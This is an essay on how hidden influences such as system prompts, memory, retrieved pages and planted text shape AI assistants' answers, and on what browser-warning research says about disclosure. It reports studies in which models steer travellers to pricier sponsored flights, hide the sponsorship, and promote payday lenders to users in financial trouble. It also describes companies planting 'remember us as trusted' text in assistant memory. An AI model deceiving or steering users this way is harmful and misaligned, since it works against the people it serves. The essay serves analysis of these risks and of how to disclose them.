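# Telling Users What Influenced an AI Assistant's Answer: Evidence and Design

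## What can shape an AI assistant's answer without the user knowing?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. The model receives much more text than the user's question. Most of this text is invisible to the user, and any part of it can change the answer.

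A hidden influence is anything that changes an assistant's answer but that the user cannot see in the conversation. Many hidden influences are harmless and make assistants more useful, such as a bank's instruction to its assistant to discuss only banking. But a travel site may instruct its assistant to promote airlines that pay the site a commission, and a traveller who knew this might well choose another flight. The obvious remedy is disclosure, meaning a message telling the user that something influenced, or may have influenced, an answer. Browsers have warned people about dangerous sites for years, and doctors and financial advisers declare their conflicts of interest, so there is a good deal of evidence on how people respond to such messages, though some of it is discouraging.

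### What the model receives

An AI assistant's operator is the company that deploys it and writes its standing instructions. OpenAI operates ChatGPT and also built its model, while an airline or a shop more often rents a model from a developer. The operator's instructions form the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user usually cannot read. The system prompt sets the assistant's tone, the topics it may discuss and what it should refuse, and it can include commercial instructions. Developers train models to follow the operator's instructions over the user's when the two conflict.

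Information that the assistant's software has stored about the user can also shape an answer. According to a February security report by Microsoft (2026), this memory can include preferred formats, recurring tasks, details of past projects and contacts, and explicit rules such as always answering formally. Some services add a profile with the user's location or interests.

The software may then search the web, or a company's own files, and paste passages into the model's input. It may also call tools, which are other programs such as a flight database or a shop's catalogue, and paste in their output. Tool results can contain ads. *Ads for Agents* (November 2026) measures tool servers that serve ads to AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks for a user.

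All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of text. Developers mark who wrote each part, but these marks do not reliably stop the model from treating a sentence in a web page as an instruction. Outsiders exploit this by placing text meant for the assistant where a person is unlikely to look, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

The last influence is training, which leaves tendencies in a model's numerical weights rather than in any text. A model may favor certain brands or agree readily, for example, so two models given identical inputs can recommend different things.

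| Influence | Who introduces it | Does the operator know? | Would the user object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, sometimes for a sponsor | Yes, though perhaps not how strongly it acts | Rarely to rules of style; often to a paid preference |
| Memory and profile | The user, or software that takes notes on the user | That it exists, seldom what one entry does | If an entry is wrong, stale or used to steer a purchase |
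| Retrieved pages | Whoever wrote the pages, and the search engine that ranked them | That a search ran, not whether the pages are honest | If a page is unreliable or has an interest in the answer |
| Tool results | The firm that runs the tool | In part | If payment decided the order of results |
| Planted text | An outsider | Usually not | Almost always |
| Training habits | The model's developer, often by accident | Seldom in detail | It depends on the habit |

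An operator that takes a sponsor's money knows what it would have to disclose but has a financial reason not to. Planted text is different because the operator would willingly warn users about it but doesn't know it is there. A rule requiring operators to disclose what they know would therefore cover sponsorship but not planted text.

Determining whether a user would object to an influence is harder, because people differ. One workable test is whether the user would want to look at the answer again after learning of it.

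### A paid preference in the system prompt

The best measurements so far concern sponsorship. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt named a few airlines that paid the site a commission and asked the model to prioritize their flights, but this was deliberately worded as a suggestion the model could decline. A simulated user then asked for help with a trip, and the model chose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsors at random in every trial, so no airline's reputation can explain the result.

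Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight over half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

The traveller gets a different recommendation for a reason that appears nowhere on the screen. This is true even if a model that follows its operator's suggestion is working as designed, though that does affect who is to blame.

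The operator may not understand the effect of the system prompt either. When Wu and colleagues replaced the soft suggestion with an order to serve only the customer, many models became fairer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. A company could therefore publish a system prompt that tells its assistant to serve only the customer, and the assistant could still favor sponsors.

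Personal details mattered as well. On average the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and to 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. To separate the user's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues gave the models explicit figures for the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation to their choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c − s)/w + γrs

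Here c is the price of the cheap flight, s the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The baseline α is how readily a model recommends the sponsored flight regardless of these values. The β term is the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth. It counts against the sponsored flight and shrinks as the user gets richer. The γ term is the amount of money earned in commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was inconsistent.

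Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern when they repeated the test on an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10 to 15% of trials when the user was worth $500, and in 88 to 93% when the user was worth $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most seven percentage points. The effect of wealth is somewhat reasonable, because a rich traveller loses less by overpaying. But a notice that mentioned only the sponsor would omit the user's wealth, the input that affected this model's recommendations most.

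In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, the simulated user asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. On average, 65% of the replies that did so omitted that the airline was a sponsor, with rates of 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude was among the models least likely to mention the sponsorship, even though it had the lowest of the sponsored-recommendation rates above and never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any model's replies, so a user who checked those details would have found nothing wrong.

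These omission rates deserve some caution because Wu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, grade the replies, and results can depend heavily on the grader. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three grading models. Two of them counted a concealed sponsorship in about a third of the replies, while the other counted one in 5%. Even on the simpler question of which flight a reply recommended, the graders' figures ranged from 47% to 71%. The finding that models often follow the cue seems secure, but the estimates of how often they hide it are much less so.

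Maier and colleagues tested twelve models, ten of them open-weight models that anyone can download. Under the same sponsorship cues, the rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, which gives some idea of how much training affects the rate. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, whereas the earlier study's figures imply about 71%. Maier and colleagues attribute the drop to OpenAI changing the model without changing its name. If they are right, users who had learned how far to trust GPT-4o would have had to learn it again, without being told that the model had changed.

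They also tested a sentence that users could add to their own messages, asking for a neutral comparison table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable choice. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but the sentence also told the model to choose by price, and a different sentence with only the price rule worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 2.4% on the open-weight models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20%. Most of the reduction seems to come from users stating what they want from the answer. A disclosure notice could suggest doing this, though it helps only when users know what to ask for.

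Other cases are worse than an overpriced flight. In one test, the system prompt asked a general assistant to promote sponsors, including payday lenders, and the user said they were in financial trouble. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 100 of their trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search, so they don't depend on the grader. Wu and colleagues found a rate of 71% for the newer GPT-5.1.

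Neither study involved real customers, and neither shows that any company runs its assistant this way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of the advertising now live in AI products, found no publicly documented system with an open auction for placing sponsored content inside the generated text. Assistants in late 2026 also run on newer models than either study tested. The experiments do show that a mild sentence in a place users cannot see is enough to influence an assistant's answer.

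### Text that companies planted in memory

Outsiders have already tried to influence assistants for commercial gain. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct pieces of text written to put a promotional claim in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses, one of which sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The text was typically an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, and the companies hid it behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page.

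Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded, so its report can't be used to estimate how many users received a distorted answer. It noted that success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The report does show that ordinary companies will try, which matters because an assistant's memory outlasts the conversation. Someone who clicks a summary button in March may get a tilted recommendation in May, with no sign that the click influenced it.

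### What assistants show their users now

ChatGPT has the most elaborate commercial display, and OpenAI keeps changing it. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first trial on 9 February, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Subscribers to the more expensive plans do not see ads.

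The ads appear below the answer in a separate, labeled box. The label originally read "Sponsored" and was at the top left. By late June OpenAI had shortened it to "Ad" and moved it to the right, though the only evidence for this change is one AI-assisted item on a German trade site, *ChatGPT Ads* (2026). In October OpenAI added a larger visual format, which OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows on the screen while the user waits for an image.

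OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one system writes the reply, while a separate one turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and has a language model nominate candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the ad system also runs auctions. If so, ChatGPT's ads would be quite unlike the sponsored flights, where payment influenced the recommendation itself. Users cannot check from the screen whether this is true.

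Users can open a panel titled "What shapes the ads you see", which lists the current topic, the ads they have hidden or engaged with, and their past chats and memory. They can also view a history of the ads they saw, switch off personalisation, or turn off ads on the Free plan in return for fewer daily messages. The panel gives a fairly detailed explanation of what influenced the ad, but users get no such panel for the answer above it.

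Since September, the boundary between advertising and answers has become harder to see. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents on 16 September. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation about the product with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The Korean reporter 최 (2026) wrote in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI clearly marks these conversations as advertising, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats, and is testing them with some advertisers in the United States. The sponsor influences what the user reads in these conversations, and the label covers the whole conversation instead of a box.

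Other companies place their ads differently. Microsoft separates paid ads in Copilot from the response. Google puts ads above and below its AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. In some markets, it also puts ads inside the summaries.

Users are told less about influences other than advertising. Assistants that search the web link to the pages they consulted, but the links don't show how much each page changed the answer. Most assistants let users view their stored memories in the settings. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is six menus down, and users can delete single entries or turn the feature off there. Users can find a planted memory in the list, but they have to suspect one first.

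A few developers publish system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI released Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt made the assistant bring up South African politics unasked. These releases cover the developers' own apps but not the prompt that a bank or travel site writes for an assistant built on the same model, which is where a sponsor's airline would appear.

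### Noticing, understanding, behaviour and judgment

Suppose one of these displays works. There are four different things that could mean, and studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

Users can notice that a disclosure is there without understanding it. Someone who takes the "Ad" label to mean that a company paid for the answer above it has noticed the label but, by OpenAI's account, misread it. A disclosure changes behaviour when people act differently, for example by clicking less or leaving for another site. It improves judgment when they rely on the assistant where it deserves reliance and not where it doesn't. People can notice and understand a disclosure without acting on it, and they can change what they do but choose worse than before.

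In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Both findings could mean that people understand the ads and find them acceptable, but they fit equally well if people have barely looked at them.

Researchers favour noticing and behaviour because these are easy to record. To measure judgment, an experimenter has to know which answers a hidden influence has distorted, and outside a laboratory hardly anyone does. Inside one it is simple enough. The experimenter prepares some sound answers and some distorted ones, shows people both, and counts how often they follow each. The difference is a measure of discrimination:

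discrimination = share of sound answers followed − share of distorted answers followed

An experiment on disclosure has to include both sound and distorted answers. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends headphones. Some of its recommendations are sound, but in others a sponsor's payment has moved a worse pair to the top. Without disclosure, shoppers follow 58% of the sound recommendations and 60% of the distorted ones, so they cannot tell the two apart. The shop then tries two different notices.

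| | Sound answers followed | Distorted answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58% | 60% | −2 points |
| Notice A | 58% | 40% | +18 points |
| Notice B | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Both notices cut the rate at which people followed distorted answers by 20 points, so an experimenter who tested only distorted answers would rate them equally good. But Notice A improved people's judgment, while Notice B made them distrust all advice more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

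Distrust can make people reject good answers, and this harm grows as distorted answers become rarer. If 100 of every 1,000 recommendations were distorted, Notices A and B would each save 20 shoppers from a bad recommendation, but Notice B would also make 162 others miss a good one, while Notice A would make nobody miss one.

The flight experiments suggest that a real disclosure could easily turn out like Notice B. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the cheap flight in 72% of trials, although the sponsor's cue was in its system prompt every time. A standing notice that the site has sponsors would have appeared on those answers as well as on the 28% that favoured the sponsor. The notice could still help if it prompted travellers to compare the two fares, because they could then see which kind of answer they had received. But a traveller who only took it as a reason to trust the assistant less would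 be discarding mostly good advice.

Discrimination does not account for the size of the harm. An overpriced pair of headphones counts the same as a payday loan, so a notice that protects people from the loan could be worth having even if it scored worse than Notice A.

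## Do people obey and understand browser warnings that stop them?

Browser makers can show different versions of a message to thousands of people during ordinary browsing and count how each group responds, which few other researchers of disclosure can do. Much of what they have learned concerns blocking warnings, which stop the task until the user chooses what to do. People can hardly miss these warnings, so the open questions are whether they obey and understand them.

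### What an SSL warning means

The SSL warning is the most studied of these messages. SSL and its successor TLS encrypt the traffic between a browser and a website and let the browser check that it has reached the right server. The server has to present a certificate, a digital identity document from an organisation that the browser trusts. If the certificate fails the check, the browser stops the connection and shows a full-page warning, because someone on the network could be reading or altering the traffic even if the site itself is honest.

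Browser security warnings are sometimes caused by a real attack. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Syrians who saw these warnings when the country's Telecom Ministry allegedly attacked people using Facebook. Usually the cause is more ordinary, such as an expired certificate, a café wifi network that requires a login, or an employer filtering traffic. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Adrienne Porter Felt of Google's Chrome security team attributed 20% of the errors on one class of strictly protected sites to wrong clocks on users' computers. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of spurious warnings at hundreds of millions a month.

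Browsers also block sites on a list of known malware and phishing pages (phishing pages imitate trusted sites to steal passwords). Mistakes on that list are so rare that *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) treats them as negligible. Leaving is therefore almost always the right response to a phishing warning, while the right response to an SSL warning depends on the site and the network.

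### From the laboratory to the field

Early laboratory studies suggested that people would click through almost any warning. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people to look things up online and showed them SSL warnings as they did so. According to Akhawe and Felt's review, 55% of participants clicked through on bank sites in Firefox 3, 90% in Firefox 2 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, the rates were 60%, 95% and 100% respectively. In a smaller study by Dhamija and colleagues (2006), 15 of 22 people clicked past a warning without reading it, and only one could later tell the researchers what it had said.

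Phishing warnings looked more promising. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, told 60 people they were in a study of online shopping. The participants bought paper clips from Amazon and something cheap from eBay with their own cards. The researchers then sent them emails that imitated the two shops, and nearly everyone followed a link to a fake login page. Their response there depended on the warning.

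| Warning on the fake page | People in group | Understood what it meant | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, blocking | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, blocking | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | – | 9 |

The passive warning was a small box that people could dismiss by accident while typing, and it worked no better than no warning. Both blocking warnings protected people, but Firefox's was far more effective. Nine people who saw Internet Explorer's blocking warning entered their details, and nobody who saw Firefox's did. Internet Explorer's warning did worse partly because it looked much like the browser's page for certificate errors, which several participants said they had learned to ignore. The difference is hard to attribute to chance, but the groups were small and people used their usual browser, so other differences between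 the groups could have contributed.

Laboratory settings may also have made people careless. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of all participants clicked through an SSL warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the *Crying Wolf* experiment and got similar results, but more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them, some because they felt safe there and others because they wanted to finish the task.

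Akhawe and Felt got round the problem by counting what people did on their own computers. In May and June 2013 they gathered data on 25.4 million warnings from Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage statistics. These are the adherence rates, meaning the share of warnings after which people turned back:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Phishing | 90.9% | 82.0% |
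| SSL | 67.0% | 29.8% |

Each rate is a percentage of warnings rather than of people, and the one for Firefox's SSL warning is based on only 10,976 warnings, all in pre-release versions. Even so, people obeyed most of the warnings in the table far more often than laboratory studies had suggested. The exception is Chrome's SSL warning, which people ignored 70% of the time.

### Why Chrome's users turned back less often

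*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) tested how much of the 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates came from the design of the warning. The researchers built a replica of Firefox's warning into Chrome and showed it to a random share of users. Over ten days, people clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's standard warnings and 56.1% of the replicas, which accounts for 12 points of the gap. The real Firefox also had a final dialog box at which 15% of people turned back, and a similar box might have lowered Chrome's rate by another 8 points. Design therefore explained somewhere between a third and a half of the gap.

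The researchers were less successful at finding out which part of the design mattered. In all, they measured 130,754 warnings across seven versions. Adding a drawing of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's page changed the click-through rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. Removing the human figure from the Firefox page made no difference, and neither did restyling the page in Google's colours. The replica took two clicks to get past, but 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. That left the text, the layout and the choice of default button as the likely causes.

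Some of the remaining gap may come from how the browsers handled warnings rather than how seriously people took them. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times. She makes the same two decisions in either browser, but she clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. Chrome also did not let people bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out cases where they would probably have been most careful. The researchers calculated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the gap. Adherence rates depend a good deal on which decisions are counted, and comparing two assistants' disclosures by how often users act on them will raise the same problem.

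### New words and a new page

The Chrome team then tried to write a better SSL warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues mainly wanted people to understand it and, failing that, to obey it. They followed the research literature's advice to be brief, plain and specific. The old warning included the phrase "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" and required about an eleventh-grade reading level. They headed the new warning "Your connection is not private" and wrote, at close to a sixth-grade level, that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

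The team thought that someone who understood an SSL warning would know that the attacker is on the network, that only the data on this one website is at risk, and that an error on a well-run site such as a bank's is more worrying because such sites seldom make mistakes. They tested the new text and the existing texts of four browsers on each point. They collected 7,537 answers from people who each answered one question to get into a website that normally charges.

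One question was what might happen if you ignored the error while checking your email. The options were that your computer might get malware and that a hacker might read your email. With the new text, 49.2% of people correctly chose the hacker, compared with between 35.9% and 39.3% with the other texts. Guessing would have given 50%, so people who saw the new text did no better than chance, and the other texts seem to have led people towards the wrong answer.

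Respondents did no better at identifying which data was at risk. When the error was on Bank of America's site, 18% of those who saw the new text picked bank statements, while 65% picked everything on the list, including documents on their own computer. None of the texts made a significant difference. Respondents did think a hacker was more likely to succeed when they were paying bills than when they were watching movies. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that people can judge false alarms. But the rating for banking was much the same whichever text respondents saw, so they probably already believed this. They may also have meant only that hackers care more about bank balances.

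Felt and colleagues suspect that their advice was contradictory, because a warning can hardly be brief and free of jargon while also explaining where the attacker is and what they can see. People also spend little time on warnings. In the field, they made half of their decisions about Chrome's SSL warnings within 2.1 seconds.

The team also changed how the page looked. Chrome's old warning made its two buttons equally prominent. On the new page, the button for leaving was bright blue, and the option to proceed was a grey text link that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The team ran four versions at once on pre-release copies of Chrome to separate the effect of the wording from that of the design.

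| Text | Design | Adherence | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new wording raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new design raised it by another 26. Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, and adherence rose from 37% in the old warning's last month to 62%. Around New Year it was still 61%, across 26.5 million warnings. Novelty is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, especially as most people saw at most one SSL warning a month.

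Some of the people counted as adhering may not have meant to heed the warning. People who missed the "Advanced" link might have given up or opened the same site in another browser, and the team couldn't count either group. The team monitored Chrome's help centre and found no complaints from people who couldn't get through, which is reassuring but fairly weak evidence.

### Obedience without understanding

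Felt's slides sum up the result as "Opinionated design works where text fails". Her team uses "opinionated design" to mean using visual cues to promote the choice they recommend. It can protect people who don't understand what is happening. In the experiment by Egelman and colleagues, two participants closed the warning, went back to the email and clicked the link again four or five times, because they thought the site was broken. The warning kept them safe, but they learned nothing from it. Of those who heeded the warnings, 32% still thought the emails came from Amazon and eBay, and so believed that their orders would be cancelled. The warning had kept them off a fake page, but it would not have helped them with the next fake email.

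Knowing more does not reliably make people obey warnings either. Egelman and colleagues found that people who could say what phishing was were more likely to heed phishing warnings. But in Akhawe and Felt's data, Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than most, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux gives no protection against phishing, so this looks like misplaced confidence.

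Understanding may not matter much for phishing warnings, since turning back is almost always right. It matters more for SSL warnings, but Felt and colleagues could not tell which of their warnings came from real attacks, so their data don't measure how well people distinguished safe connections from dangerous ones. The extra people who turned back may have escaped an attacker, or they may have abandoned a harmless site with an expired certificate. I expect most of them did the latter, because so many SSL warnings are spurious.

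There is still a case for discouraging everyone from clicking through warnings. Akhawe and Felt describe one school of thought that would give users enough information to recognise and dismiss a false alarm, and another that would discourage them every time, because site owners who lose visitors have a reason to fix their certificates. Akhawe and Felt wanted people to heed every warning and browser makers to reduce the number of false ones. This seems right to me for browsers, because waiting until tomorrow to visit a website is usually a minor inconvenience, while a dissident who goes ahead could be imprisoned.

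Later attempts to improve the wording of warnings have made little difference. Malkin, Mathur and colleagues (2017), in *Personalized Security Messaging*, wrote versions of a warning to suit different styles of decision-making and tried them on 1,276 people, but most had no detectable effect. Reeder and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, may have found out why. They asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning why they had gone ahead or turned back. People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, stood out. The researchers concluded that further progress would mean clearing up a range of small misunderstandings, which one sentence on a warning page is unlikely to do.

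Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had never visited but often ignored them on sites they knew. Ignoring them is understandable but risky, because a reputable site can load an infected advertisement without its owner knowing. Familiarity may well also lead people who have used an assistant every day for a year to ignore warnings about its answers.

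### An assistant often has no back button

Chrome's design works by making it easier to turn back than to continue, and the team could do this because nearly everyone can tolerate turning back. An assistant's users often don't have such a simple alternative. Suppose a travel site stopped its customers with a page saying that sponsors may have influenced the recommended flight, with a bright blue button to discard the answer. Customers who clicked it would still need a flight, and they might well have discarded a good answer. They could try another travel site, but it might have sponsors too.

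For some influences, the assistant can offer a safe option. If a stored memory has shaped an answer, the assistant could offer to answer again without it. If the system prompt names sponsors, a button could add the instruction to choose by price, which worked very well when Maier and colleagues tested it. I think a prominent button of this kind is the most promising idea to borrow from browsers. The browser experiments don't show that people would press it, though, and an operator that earns a commission may prefer to make a different button prominent. If an instruction has shaped the whole conversation, there may be no version free of its influence to go back to.

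When there is no safe option to promote, users have to weigh the answer themselves, so a disclosure has to inform them. Informing users was the part the Chrome team tried hardest to get right, and it failed. The field results are also more than ten years old and come from people who saw about one SSL warning a month, whereas someone may ask an assistant twenty questions in a morning.

Research on email offers some evidence about where to put a message. In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) asked 701 people to go through ten emails, three of which contained a phishing link, and test whether the links worked. Some participants saw a banner at the top of the email, others a full-page browser warning after clicking, and others a small warning beside the link that showed the link's true address. A control group saw no warning. People clicked through less often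 with the warning beside the link than with the banner. The most effective version disabled the original link, so anyone who wanted to continue had to click the true address inside the warning. It made little difference whether the warning was always visible or appeared only when the mouse passed over the link.

*Anti-Phishing Warnings in Email Inboxes*, Petelka's summary of the research, adds that warnings beside the link work better than full-page browser warnings, which appear only after people have decided to click. A short delay before the link becomes active can also help. *Restricting the Link* (Petelka, Berens and colleagues, 2025) describes both restrictions as ways to make people look at the address before they visit it.

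An assistant's equivalent would be a note next to the recommended flight instead of a banner above the chat. To book, the traveller might have to click a link inside the note, next to the sponsor's name and the price of the cheapest alternative. This could work well, but the 2019 experiment is imperfect evidence for it. Participants had been told to check links, which is an unusual reason to click on one. The experiment also put no warnings on harmless links, so it's unclear whether people got better at distinguishing good links from bad or just clicked less on any link with a warning.

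The best evidence that warnings should include explanations comes from what people do when there is no warning. *Embedding Training Within Warnings Improves Skills of Identifying Phishing Webpages* (2019) compared Chrome's phishing warning with versions that also taught people how to recognise a fake page. All the versions worked about equally well while they were on screen, but in two later phases without warnings, people who had received the training did better than those who had seen only Chrome's warning. This benefit would not have shown up if the experiment had stopped after the first phase. Assistants' users will often be without a warning too, because an operator can't warn them about planted text that it hasn't found.

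## Do people notice symbols and labels that do not interrupt them?

Most disclosures in AI products are passive indicators, meaning symbols, labels or banners that inform people without stopping them. Examples include the "Ad" label beneath a ChatGPT answer and a link to a source. Browser makers have relied on passive indicators since the 1990s. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether people look at them, and most people don't while they are busy with something else. Indicators attached to one suspicious item have worked better than those in a fixed place on the screen.

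### Spotting a fake website

The best-known passive indicator is the padlock in a browser's address bar. It appears when a page loads over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic with SSL or TLS. It means only that the connection is private, so the site may still be fraudulent.

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst asked 22 people to judge whether each of 19 websites was real or fake. Twelve were fake. They told participants to expect fakes, which should have made them more careful than people usually are. On average, participants judged 75% of the real sites and 47% of the fakes to be real, a difference of 28 percentage points.

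The browser's signs did little to help participants judge the sites. Fifteen of the 22 said they never paid attention to the padlock. Firefox also turned its address bar yellow on encrypted pages, but 17 people didn't notice, and one regular Firefox user had thought the colour was part of the website's design. The five people who judged the sites only by what was on the page got the five lowest scores. Some of those who did look for padlocks gave more weight to one on the page than to the browser's own, although any site can display a picture of a padlock.

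The most convincing fake was a copy of the Bank of the West's homepage at "bankofthevvest.com", with two v's in place of the w. Twenty people thought it was real, and two of them mentioned its animated bear, which they thought would be hard to copy. Only five people accepted a genuine mobile page from the broker E*Trade. It had real encryption but no pictures, and its address belonged to another company.

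Toolbars were an early attempt to make the browser's information more prominent by displaying facts or warnings about the site above the page. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel tested several in 2006 and asked participants to pay attention to them. According to Dhamija and colleagues, fake sites still tricked participants into giving up information 34% of the time. Many participants didn't look at the toolbar, and others saw its warning but explained it away because the page looked right.

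### Taking the signs away

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested what people do when familiar signs disappear. They asked 67 customers of one bank to log in several times and look up minor details such as the date of their last statement. Some used their own accounts, and the rest played a role with a test account.

The researchers first removed the padlock and the letters "https". The bank also displayed a picture that each customer had chosen above the password box, so that customers could recognise the real site. At the next login, the researchers replaced this picture with a notice claiming that the feature was under "maintanance". Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page warning. The table shows how many people entered their passwords anyway.

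| Change to the site | All participants | Those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture removed | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose actions they couldn't confirm. Everyone also encountered the changes in the same order, so some people may have been suspicious by the time they reached the warning. That makes it hard to say exactly how much better the warning was, but the order can't explain why nobody reacted to the first change.

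Ignorance doesn't fully explain it either. Three participants mentioned the HTTPS signs in a later questionnaire, but only while explaining their reaction to something else. The bank had also repeatedly told its customers not to log in without the picture.

### A company's name in the address bar

Browsers later tried displaying a company's name next to the web address, a sign that was supposed to be easier to understand. To get it, the company had to prove its legal identity and pay extra for an "extended validation" certificate. A fake PayPal site could get an ordinary certificate and a padlock, but it was not supposed to be able to display "PayPal, Inc."

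Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested this sign in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019). For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the company name from a random 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of copies of Chrome. If people relied on the name, some should have hesitated when it disappeared from their bank's site.

People who were not shown the name behaved much like those who were. Both groups submitted forms at the same rate (43.5%), were equally willing to let Chrome fill in their credit card details, and spent about as long on each page. The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most popular sites with these certificates and found a clear difference on only one, where people without the name loaded about 14 pages each, compared with 19 for the others. That might be a real effect, but the researchers could not adjust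 this measure for how much each group browsed in general.

Clicking the name opened a panel about the site's security and permissions. People opened this panel on 0.25% of page loads when the name was shown and on 0.02% when it wasn't. They rarely used the panel once it was open, and each action the researchers tracked, such as inspecting the certificate, followed fewer than 2% of openings. Many of the clicks may have been accidental, since the name was a large target.

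These figures suggest that putting an assistant's disclosures behind a small "why this answer?" button is risky. Even an excellent explanation would rarely be read if users opened it on only one page load in 400. An assistant's users might be more curious than people visiting their bank, but a designer would need evidence of that before relying on it.

In a survey, Thompson and colleagues also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions put the wrong country, such as Russia or Brazil, beside the company name. A fake site could do the same, because someone can register a company with the same name in another country. The wrong country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% of any group remarked on it.

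The researchers also showed over 1,000 people a Google login page with a suspicious web address, formatting the address in several ways to draw attention to the part that mattered. None of the formats made a significant difference either. Apple had already removed the company name from Safari by then, and Google moved Chrome's into the panel later in 2019.

### Why a missing sign is hard to notice

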